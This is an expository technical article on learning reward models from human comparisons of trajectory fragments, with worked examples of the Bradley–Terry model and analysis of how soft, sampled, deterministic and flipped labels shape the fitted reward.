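# Learning rewards from comparisons of trajectory fragments: the effects of label noise and soft labels

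## How a reward is learned from comparisons of trajectory fragments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number, which is easy for a board game but hard for many other tasks. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, but almost nobody could write a formula over joint angles and speeds that gives high values for backflips and low values for everything else.

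A reward function can be learned from human comparisons instead of written by hand. A person watches two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this method up to deep neural networks, and much later work starts from their version. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

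The agent learns nearly everything about the task from people's choices between fragments, so the form and accuracy of those choices are important. The training data can record each choice as a yes or no, or as a probability. A person may choose the worse fragment by accident, because they habitually look at the wrong thing, or because their preferences differ from other people's.

A *trajectory* is the record of what the agent observed and did during an episode, which is one attempt at the task. A *fragment* is a short run of consecutive observations and actions cut from a trajectory; papers also call it a segment or, when a person watches it as video, a clip. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a fragment or an episode. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and the *reward model* is the network that assigns a reward to each step.

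### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the predicted rewards. The second cuts pairs of fragments out of those trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model to the first. The reward therefore changes while the policy is still learning from it, so the researchers chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that cope well with such changes.

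The first clips come from an untrained policy, so they show no sensible behaviour. They supply a quarter of all comparisons in the robotics tasks and the first 500 in the Atari video games. Requests for comparisons become less frequent as training goes on but continue, because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and a reward model fitted only to early clips did poorly.

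To choose which pairs to show people, the method trains three reward models, each on its own resampled copy of the answers. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three models' predictions differ most, so that people spend their time where the answer is least certain. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

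The person sees two clips, each one to two seconds long. Most of the labellers were contractors who had read a short description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per answer on average. The instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed, not how the agent had got into its situation. For some tasks, the instructions also covered how to weigh different moments within a clip. For example, labellers should prefer a robot arm that stays at a medium distance from its target throughout to one that spends half the clip near the target and half far away.

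Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, which leaks information about the goal even to an agent that never sees the true reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed variable-length episodes. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about through the comparisons. The documentation for imitation, a software library that implements the method, includes a warning about variable-length episodes, and by default the library stops with an error if it finds trajectories of different lengths.

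### From choices to rewards: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model to choices requires some rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two fragments and R(σ) for the return that the reward model predicts. The probability that the person prefers the first fragment is then

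$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in returns, so it depends only on that difference. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

For example, a reward model might assign rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 to the three steps of one fragment, and 1.0, 1.0 and 0 to the three steps of another. The returns are the sums of these rewards, 3 and 2. Their difference is 1, so the probability of preferring the first fragment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. It would be 0.5 if the returns were equal and about 0.95 if the first return were larger by 3.

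The person's answer becomes a label y, which is 1 if they chose the first fragment and 0 if they chose the second. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\big]$$

In the example, if the person picks the first fragment the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If they pick the second it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the predicted difference in returns is simply P − y, so the first answer pushes the difference up with a force of 0.27 and the second pushes it down with a force of 0.73. An answer that the model already predicted changes it little, and a surprising one moves it nearly three times as hard. (This also means that a surprising wrong answer gets the same large push as a surprising right one.)

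Each label applies to the summed reward of a whole fragment and doesn't show which step made the fragment better. The reward model must therefore be fitted by finding a single assignment of rewards to steps whose sums agree with the labels across hundreds or thousands of fragments that contain similar moments.

Comparisons leave two things about the reward undetermined. The first is a constant added to the reward at every step. Adding 10 to every step in the example changes the returns to 33 and 32, but the difference is still 1, so every prediction stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how people judge such pairs, treats this as an identifiability problem and reports a second round of comparisons chosen to resolve it. The shift would be harmful if episodes could end early, because a large positive constant would favor long episodes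 and a large negative one would favor finishing quickly. It is harmless when episodes have a fixed length.

The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards unless we know how random the choices are. Doubling every reward in the example raises the difference in returns to 2 and the probability to 0.88. But the difference can also be divided by a *temperature*, where a higher temperature means more random choices. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature brings the probability back to 0.73, so the answers alone cannot distinguish large rewards judged erratically from small rewards judged carefully. Christiano and colleagues avoid both problems by normalising the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before the policy trains on them.

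The model also assumes that people compare sums of reward, which they may not do. If a clip shows a car speeding smoothly towards a wall but ends before the crash, the sum includes no penalty for crashing, yet many viewers would still mark the car down. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* compares summed reward with an alternative, regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. Christiano and colleagues also leave the sum undiscounted, which assumes that the viewer does not care when in the clip something happens.

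### How an answer becomes a label

Christiano and colleagues' labellers could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded pairs marked "can't tell" and stored every remaining comparison as the two fragments and a distribution over them. A choice of left or right put all the weight on the chosen fragment, giving a label of 1 or 0, and a tie split the weight evenly, giving 0.5. In the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task, two pendulums that had both fallen counted as a tie, whereas a pendulum off the edge of the screen might call for "can't tell".

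Later work has mostly kept this scheme. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated teachers, which are programs that answer comparisons from a known true reward. The teacher can return a tie when the fragments' true returns differ by less than a set threshold, and can skip the pair when neither fragment reaches a minimum return. In one test, *STAIR* (2025) let human labellers say that the first clip was better, that the second was better, or that the two were indistinguishable.

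Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, filter out ties on the grounds that they do not help to discriminate between fragments. Christiano and colleagues keep ties and argue that they carry significant information as long as they do not become too common. The formula supports keeping them. With y = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two predicted returns are equal, so in the worked example a tie would push the difference of 1 back towards 0. A tie cannot rank the fragments, but it provides some information about the size of the gap between their returns, which labels of 1 and 0 provide only indirectly.

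The loss does not restrict y to those three values. The documentation of imitation describes the stored number as the probability that the first fragment is preferred, and adds that it is typically 0, 1 or 0.5. A target strictly between 0 and 1 that is read as a probability, such as 0.73, is a *soft label*. A person who clicks left or right supplies a 0 or a 1, so a soft label has to come from another source, such as the pooled answers of several people or a simulated teacher that returns its preference probability. The simulated teacher in imitation normally uses this probability to draw a 0 or 1 at random, which is a *sampled label*, but a single setting makes it return the probability itself. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the fragment with the higher true return, which gives a *deterministic label*, and it returns 0.5 when the returns are equal.

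### Why fragments, and how long

Comparing fragments is a compromise between comparing single frames and comparing whole episodes, and the reasons for it mostly concern the time people spend making comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robotics tasks and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. A still picture of a robot in mid-stride does not show whether it is speeding up or about to fall. In general, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Labellers needed a while to understand the situation even in very short clips, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly linearly with length. The team looked for the shortest clip length at which this linear growth held, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 timesteps, depending on the task)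 and 25 timesteps, or 1.7 seconds, for the Atari games.

Earlier researchers had tried comparing both short and long trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), showed a simulated expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to a target behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate whole policies for an expert to rank, first in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) and then in *APRIL* (2012), where the expert compared each new demonstration with the best so far. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as in that whole-trajectory approach, in less than ten times the human time.

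*SP3O* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off between fragment length and number of pairs, though for a method that trains the policy directly from fragment preferences, without a reward model. If a person can view N timesteps per update, fragments of length L yield N/(2L) pairs, so 6,000 timesteps yield 3,000 pairs of single steps but only 100 pairs of 30-step fragments. The analysis assumes that the person also has to guess how good each fragment's final state is for the future. At L = 1, the error in that guess enters at full size as a constant. Longer fragments discount this error but leave fewer pairs, which increases the variance of the estimate. The best length balances the two errors. The derivation does not carry over directly to a fitted reward model, where the person judges only what the clip shows, but longer fragments still mean fewer pairs for the same number of timesteps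 viewed.

In practice people pick a length by judgement. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) call the choice challenging and suggest that the person or the agent might adjust the length during training. Eight years after Christiano and colleagues, *STAIR* still used clips of about one second in its human preference test. A fixed length also has a small side effect, noted in the documentation of the imitation library. Steps near the beginning and end of an episode appear in fewer fragments, so the reward model gets less training data from them. With the library's default of 100 steps per fragment, only one possible fragment contains the first step, while a step in the middle of a long episode can appear in 100 different ones.

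### Four things called noise

Suppose we collect 100 answers for the pair in the worked example, whose true returns are 3 and 2, and 73 favour the first fragment. Researchers would call the other 27 noise. At least four different processes could have produced those 27 answers, and we cannot distinguish between these processes from the count for this one pair.

*Choice randomness* is variation in answers that shrinks as the difference in returns grows. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model at a temperature of 1 picks the fragment with the higher return about 73 times out of 100 when the returns differ by 1, and about 95 times when they differ by 3. Lee and colleagues control this randomness with a rationality constant, the inverse of the temperature. At zero, the simulated teacher picks either fragment with equal probability, and in the limit of an infinite constant, it always picks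 the one with the higher return.

*Flips* reverse a label with a fixed probability, the flip rate, whatever the difference in returns. A perfect judge whose answers are flipped 27% of the time also gives 73 correct labels out of 100, and would still give 73 if the returns differed by 30. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random describes the same kind of noise, because such errors do not become less frequent as the comparison gets easier.

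*Structured error* means wrong labels whose probability depends on what the fragments contain. The 27 might all have missed a small ball that is barely visible in the first clip. Li and colleagues define a function that gives the probability of a reversed label for each pair of trajectories. A constant function produces plain flips, while one that varies with features of the trajectories, such as how similar they look, produces structured error. Lee and colleagues' short-sighted teacher, which gives more weight to the last steps of a clip, is another source of structured error. It can be consistent and still be wrong, by the true return, about the same sort of pair every time.

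*Disagreement between people* can occur without anyone making a mistake. Of 100 people, 73 might consistently prefer the first fragment and 27 the second. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses this as hidden context, which is information that affects the answers but that the reward model never receives. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements among annotators of language-model responses, and lists personal taste, answer format, the handling of refusals and annotation errors among the causes. When people want different things, there is no single true return, so a label isn't wrong just because it disagrees with the majority.

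## What soft, sampled and deterministic labels tell the reward model

Choice randomness is the only one of the four kinds of noise that the Bradley–Terry model describes, so we can work out exactly how it affects the fitted reward. The training data can record a choice as the preference probability itself (a soft label), a 0 or 1 drawn at random using that probability (a sampled label), or a 0 or 1 that marks the better fragment (a deterministic label). With unlimited data, soft and sampled labels produce the same reward model. Deterministic labels produce a different one, which in some tasks leads to the wrong policy even though every label is correct.

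### Three labels for one pair

The simulated teacher in the imitation library can produce soft, sampled or deterministic labels. Its `discount_factor` shrinks the reward by a further factor at each later step, `temperature` divides the returns, and `sample` controls whether the teacher returns the preference probability or a 0 or 1 drawn from it. The default is a sampled label at a temperature of 1 with no discounting. At a temperature of zero, the label is deterministic and `sample` makes no difference. Human labellers can only answer 0, 1 or 0.5, so the type of label can't be chosen in the same way.

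The pair in the worked example has returns of 3 and 2. Its soft label is 0.73, its sampled label is 1 about 73% of the time and 0 otherwise, and its deterministic label is always 1. A discount factor of 0.9 would reduce the difference in returns from 1 to 0.86 and the soft label to 0.70. The library sets the reward model's discount factor separately, so a user who forgets to match the two could fit a reward model that uses undiscounted sums to labels from a teacher that compared discounted ones.

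### The same average gradient, with and without variance

Write *d* for the difference in returns that the reward model predicts, *P* for the logistic function of *d*, and *y* for the label. The slope of P with respect to d is P(1 − P), so applying the chain rule to the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial d} = -y(1-P) + (1-y)P = P - y$$

The gradient for any single weight in the network is (P − y) times the derivative of d with respect to that weight. The label y appears only in the first factor.

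Let *p* be the person's true probability of preferring the first fragment. A soft label gives a slope of P − p. A sampled label gives a slope of P − 1 with probability p and P with probability 1 − p, which also averages to P − p. The table shows these slopes for the example pair. A negative slope means training raises the predicted difference.

| Predicted difference | Soft label (0.73) | Sampled label (1 or 0) | Deterministic label (1) |
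|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.50 or +0.50, average −0.23 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.27 or +0.73, average 0 | −0.27 |
| 3 | +0.22 | −0.05 or +0.95, average +0.22 | −0.05 |

On average, soft and sampled labels both pull the predicted difference towards 1, whether it starts below or above 1. The loss is linear in y, so its average is also the same under both labels for any network. Given unlimited data, even a network too small to represent the true reward would have the same best fit under either label. The loss curves upwards everywhere in d, so for a single pair it has one minimum, at P = p, where the predicted difference equals the true difference divided by the temperature.

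Sampling the label adds variance of p(1 − p) to the slope, which is 0.197 in the example, or a standard deviation of 0.44. When the model already predicts p exactly, a soft label gives a slope of zero, while a sampled label still pushes the model up by 0.27 most of the time and down by 0.73 the rest.

In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) study classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. They prove that training on true class probabilities has the same minimum as training on ordinary one-class labels. If the model can represent the true probabilities, training on them makes the gradient zero on every example at that minimum, which removes the noise that one-class labels leave in the updates. Most of the benefit depends on accurate probabilities, and convergence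 worsens as the estimates get noisier, until one-class labels do just as well. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) links lower label variance to a lower risk of overfitting.

Even with soft labels, a perfect model's loss is not zero. For the example pair, its cross-entropy is 0.58 with soft labels and averages 0.58 with sampled ones, and it would agree with only 73% of the sampled labels. The simulated teacher in the imitation library logs the mean entropy of its preference probabilities, which is the loss a perfect model would have, so that users can judge how well a reward model could do.

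### How many sampled labels an exact probability is worth

Suppose we ask for the same comparison n times and estimate p by the share of answers that favour the first fragment. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. What we want is the difference in returns, which at a temperature of 1 is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the estimated difference is

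$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires 100/(p(1 − p)) labels. That is about 510 labels when the true difference is 1, 2,200 when it is 3, and 15,000 when it is 5.

The number rises because answers favouring the worse fragment become rarer as the difference grows. At a difference of 5, only about 100 of the 15,000 answers favour the worse fragment, and nearly everything we learn about the size of the difference comes from counting them. With only 100 answers in total, there is about an even chance that none favours the worse fragment, and the best-fitting difference is then infinite. A real dataset usually has one answer per pair, which on its own puts the best-fitting difference at plus or minus infinity.

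One exact soft label replaces this counting, but under the same formula, small errors in labels near 0 or 1 can greatly change the implied difference. Rounding 0.731 to 0.73 hardly changes it, but rounding 0.9933 to 0.99 changes it from 5 to 4.6, and rounding to 1 makes it infinite. A teacher that is slightly overconfident about easy pairs can therefore greatly overestimate how much better the winning fragment is, which is one reason to take Morad and colleagues' warning about noisy estimates seriously.

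If seven of ten people prefer the first fragment, we can store their answers as ten separate labels or as one label of 0.7 with a weight of ten. Both give the same total gradient because the loss is linear in the label. The pooled label estimates the probability that a person prefers the first fragment, and it still has the sampling error of ten answers.

### What changes when pairs share a network

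Nobody would ask someone to compare the same pair of fragments 15,000 times. A reward network uses the same weights for every fragment, so a label for one pair also changes the network's predictions for other pairs.

For example, suppose that fragment A is better than fragment C by 5, and that fragment B is halfway between them. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 answers if we compare A with C. If we instead compare A with B and B with C, where each difference is 2.5, and add the two estimates, the same precision takes about 5,700 answers in total.

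*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors that govern the number of comparisons needed: margin, the size of the true difference between compared items, and connectivity, the way comparisons link items together. Wide margins are good for learning which item is better, since few answers will favor the worse item. But they are poor for learning how much better it is, as the counts above show, and intermediate items help with this.

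The number of labels needed then depends mostly on how many parameters the model has to learn. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression, where the log-odds is a weighted sum of features. A reward that is linear in features fits this form if each input is the difference between two fragments' summed features. Given exact probabilities as labels, the true weights uniquely minimize the loss once there are more examples than features and no feature is redundant, so 1,001 suitable soft labels are enough for a reward with 1,000 features.

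With sampled labels the minimum is still finite, but it is not at the true weights. Ghosh and colleagues consider the case where only a few features matter, and they bound the excess loss, which is the loss on new data minus the lowest possible loss. For plain gradient descent, and for any other method that treats all directions in feature space alike, the excess loss is at least of order (d − 1)/n, where d is now the number of features and n the number of labels. A method that favours weights with few non-zero entries achieves an excess loss of order s log d / n, where s is the number of features that matter. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, these bounds are 999/n and about 35/n, ignoring constant factors. A good guess about the form of the reward can therefore greatly reduce the number of sampled labels needed. With exact probabilities and more examples than features, plain gradient descent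 recovers the true weights without such a guess.

These results concern a model with far fewer weights than labels. With enough labels, sampled answers almost certainly contradict one another, which keeps the minimum finite. If each pair appears only once, a large network may fit every answer, including the 27 in 100 that favour the worse fragment. It would then behave as though the labels were deterministic on its training pairs. Morad and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, where the model that best fits ordinary labels is often overfitted.

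### Labels that are always right have no finite minimum

With a deterministic label of 1, the slope of the loss is P − 1, which is negative for every finite predicted difference. The loss is lower at a difference of 3 than at 1, and lower still at 10, so no finite difference minimizes it.

It does slow down. If we train a single difference from zero by gradient descent with very small steps, it grows at the rate 1/(1 + eᵈ), and solving that equation gives the training time needed to reach d:

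$$t = d + e^{d} - 1$$

The predicted difference reaches 1 after about 2.7 units of time, 3 after 22, 5 after 152 and 10 after about 22,000. The formula does not include the true difference, so the size of the predicted difference depends on when training stops, regardless of how much better one fragment is than the other.

Adding a penalty of λd²/2 to the loss also produces a minimum at a finite value of d, which depends only on the penalty. The minimum is at about 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

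The same thing happens to a whole dataset if it is *separable*, meaning that some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that with the logistic loss and a linear model, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin one, which puts the hardest example as far on the correct side as possible for weights of a given length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly increasing the length of the weights and only slowly turning their direction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the reward-learning version in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. When the response with the higher true reward is always labelled as preferred, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling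 as the predicted margins grow, so the minimiser is unbounded if the set of possible reward functions is.

In the imitation library, the practical limits on training are a default of one pass through the data per round, a small learning rate, and the AdamW optimiser. AdamW adapts its step sizes, but the 2017 proof covers only plain gradient descent, which is not interchangeable with adaptive methods, according to the 2017 paper. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict which direction the library's reward weights would take.

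Deterministic labels often lose the relative sizes of reward differences as well as their overall scale, and rescaling the whole reward afterwards can't fix that. For example, suppose three fragments have true returns of 10, 1 and 0, and the model can give each fragment any score independently of the others. Deterministic labels rank the first above the second and the second above the third. Because these labels are symmetrical, if the scores start equal, training keeps the two adjacent gaps equal, although the true gaps are 9 and 1. Soft labels would recover the true gaps, as would enough sampled labels.

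### When the order of fragments gives the wrong policy

The relative sizes of reward differences matter when a policy has to trade one outcome against another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that deterministic labels based on summed reward, with 0.5 for equal returns, can fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even with unlimited data.

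In their first example, an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which is equally likely to give a win or a loss of 10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action averages +0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. The three possible fragments rank the same way in both cases, with the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. So no number of deterministic labels can distinguish the two rewards, and a model that learns 9 when the true value is 11 fits all of them perfectly.

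Bradley–Terry choices can distinguish them. The log-odds of preferring the win to the safe outcome are the value of the win divided by the temperature, and the log-odds of preferring the safe outcome to the loss are 10 divided by the same temperature. The risky action is therefore worth taking exactly when people prefer the win to the safe outcome more reliably than the safe outcome to the loss, and we can check this without knowing the temperature.

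A moderately erratic judge's answers are far more informative about this choice than those of a very careful or very careless one. Suppose a win is worth 11 and we want the difference between the two log-odds to be twice its standard error. At a temperature of 1, people almost never get these comparisons wrong (about one answer in 60,000 for the win and one in 22,000 for the loss), and we would need very roughly 330,000 answers to each comparison. At a temperature of 10, they give the expected answer 75.0% and 73.1% of the time, and about 4,200 answers to each would be enough. At a temperature of 100, the answers are close to coin flips, and we would again need about 320,000 for each.

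Knox and colleagues give a second example, which shows that the problem in the risky example can also occur in a deterministic environment. To use simple numbers, suppose an agent can end the episode immediately for a reward of −4 or walk to the end in two steps. Walking is better if each step gives −1 (−2 in total) and worse if each step gives −3 (−6 in total). A person who compares single-step fragments without noise will prefer a walking step to the immediate ending in both versions, so the labels can't distinguish them. Longer fragments would solve this instance, but Knox and colleagues describe how to build a longer corridor that causes the same problem for any fixed fragment length.

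*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. If two models each give the better answer to a different one of two prompts, knowing which answer is better for each prompt doesn't show which prompt matters more, so it can't identify the better model. Some researchers estimate the missing strength of preference from other data, such as how long people take to answer (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

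Deterministic labels often do better than these examples suggest, because fragments contain many steps in different combinations. If a fragment with three coins beats a fragment with one gem, and the gem beats two coins, then the gem is worth between two and three coins. Each comparison gives an inequality between sums of rewards, and enough varied inequalities can narrow the proportions to a small range, even with no randomness in the labels. Deterministic labels do poorly in Knox and colleagues' examples because the environment offers too few combinations.

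### What comparisons can determine with unlimited data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly how much of a reward function can be learned from each kind of data. They ask which changes to the reward would leave all the data of that kind unchanged, because no learning algorithm could detect those changes from it. They then ask whether the changes would affect the policy, since an undetectable change is harmless if it doesn't change the best policy.

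Their "Boltzmann" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature and discount factor. Their "noiseless" comparisons correspond to deterministic labels.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Rewards for steps that can never happen | Yes |
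| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, much more | Not in general |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number | Not in general |
| Noiseless comparisons of gambles over trajectories | Potential shaping; multiplication by a positive number | Yes |

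*Potential shaping* gives every state a score and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward for each step. Over a whole trajectory the changes cancel, apart from the score of the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. (For the rows in the table, all starting states must have the same score.)

Noiseless comparisons of fragments allow much more change to the reward to go undetected, but only within limits. Except on steps that can never happen, an undetectable change must preserve the order of single-step rewards and keep a reward of zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues show that some environments allow every such change, while others allow only multiplication by a positive constant. As in the coins and gems example, richer combinations of rewards leave less room for undetectable changes.

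Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. With unlimited data, each pair appears many times, and the share of each answer converges to its exact probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability depends on the difference in returns, so it shows how much better one fragment is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the randomness. For example, errors from a fixed flip rate are equally common on easy and hard pairs, so the size of the difference can't be inferred from their frequency.

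The last row of the table offers another solution. If people could say whether they prefer a guaranteed outcome or a coin flip between a better and a worse one, their noiseless answers would reveal proportions, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Ordinary comparisons show people what happened without the odds. Knox and colleagues instead propose the regret model, which avoids the problem by judging each action against the best available one, provided people really choose that way.

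The first row assumes a wider range of comparisons than is available in practice. It includes comparisons between fragments of different lengths, such as a single step against an empty fragment, which show whether a step's reward is above or below zero. Methods that only compare fragments of equal length still cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward. Such a constant can reverse the task. In a maze example from Knox and colleagues, the best policy goes straight to the exit when the reward is −1 per step, but avoids the exit forever when it is +1.

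They also point out that the discount factor, which can change which policy is optimal, disappears from comparisons of single-step fragments because there are no later steps to discount. This is relevant to language models because researchers usually treat a whole response as one step.

### Temperature and the scale of the reward

Skalse and colleagues assume that the temperature is known. We don't know it for human labellers, so even unlimited Boltzmann comparisons from them determine the reward only up to an overall scale. The reward model in the imitation library has no temperature setting, so if the simulated teacher answers at a temperature of 2, a perfectly fitted model learns rewards half the true size.

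Experimenters can also use this equivalence in the other direction, rescaling the reward to control label noise. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests one method on several tasks whose returns have very different sizes. With raw returns and one fixed temperature, the answers would be nearly random in one task and nearly deterministic in another, so the experimenters rescale each task's true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9. For a single pair, 0.9 corresponds to a difference in returns of about 2.2. Readers can tell little about how noisy the labels are from the temperature unless they also know the typical size of the returns.

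Using a single scale also assumes that everyone has the same temperature. Suppose half of the answers come from people at a temperature of 1 and half from people at a temperature of 4. For a true difference of 1, the first fragment wins 65% of the pooled answers, which corresponds to a fitted difference of 0.60. For a true difference of 3, it wins 82%, which corresponds to a fitted difference of 1.49. The second true difference is three times the first, but the second fitted difference is only about two and a half times the first, so no single rescaling can recover both true differences.

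Whether the overall scale of the reward matters depends on how the policy is trained. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy maximises expected return. It does change the result of *maximum-entropy* methods, which add a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. Suppose two actions each end the episode immediately, and their rewards differ by 1. With a bonus weight of 1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to 88%, unless the bonus weight doubles too. Language-model training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the size of the learned reward relative to that penalty matters in the same way.

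The reward's scale can also matter during fitting. Knox and colleagues note that rescaling the reward and changing the temperature are no longer interchangeable when the loss contains other terms. For example, a penalty on large weights increases when the weights grow to scale up the reward, but not when the temperature is lowered.

Christiano and colleagues normalise the predicted rewards to a fixed standard deviation, which keeps the overall scale from drifting during training. This would also work with deterministic labels, where the raw scale depends on when training stops. But dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change their proportions. If the model has learned equal gaps between fragments whose true returns are 10, 1 and 0, the gaps stay equal.

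## What wrong labels do to the fitted reward

A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes picks the worse fragment, and the loss function already allows for this. Flipped labels, which it does not allow for, shrink the predicted differences in return towards zero, large differences far more than small ones. Structured errors, whose probability depends on what the fragments contain, can make the fitted reward rank some fragments in the wrong order, no matter how many labels we collect.

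### A constant flip rate

Let *p* be the probability that the person prefers the first fragment, and let ε be the flip rate. The recorded label is 1 if the person preferred the first fragment and no flip occurred, or if they preferred the second and the label flipped. The probability *q* of recording a 1 is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

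*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for language models. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model fitted with the usual loss to unlimited labels, some of them flipped, predicts q instead of p. Both papers study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. A response's reward is then a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model.

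If each label is flipped with probability ε, a true preference probability p becomes q, where q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). At a flip rate of 10%, every preference probability moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. The fitted reward keeps the fragments in the same order as long as ε is below one half. At exactly one half the labels are random, and above that the fitted reward reverses the order.

The reward model fits differences in return to the log-odds of the labels, and these don't all shrink by the same factor.

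| True difference in returns | Apparent difference, 10% flips | Apparent difference, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

When a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the apparent difference in reward stays below ln((1 − ε)/ε), however large the true difference is. This limit is 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%. When the model predicts a difference of *d*, the loss gradient from a flipped label on an easy pair pushes the prediction down e^*d* times as hard as the gradient from a correct label pushes it up. At 10%, there are nine correct labels for every flipped one, so the pushes balance when e^*d* = 9, or *d* ≈ 2.2.

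With deterministic labels, p is always 1 or 0, so every pair ends up at the cap, no matter how much better one fragment is than the other. Flips therefore give the loss a minimum at finite rewards, which it doesn't have without them.

### Why no single reward fits the flipped labels

Suppose three fragments have true returns of 4, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 10%. The labels then imply a gap of 1.42 between each pair of neighbouring fragments, which would put the outer two 2.83 apart. But the labels for the outer pair imply a gap of only 2.05. No assignment of returns fits all three comparisons, so the wrong labels do more than change the scale of the fitted reward.

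If we compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting compromise is a gap of 1.21 between each pair of neighbours and 2.43 between the outer pair. The model then predicts 77% for the neighbouring pairs, compared with 80% in the labels, and 92% for the outer pair, compared with 89%. If we compare only neighbours, the best-fitting gaps are 1.42 each. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs we compare. Without flips, any mix of pairs that links all three fragments would eventually lead to the same reward.

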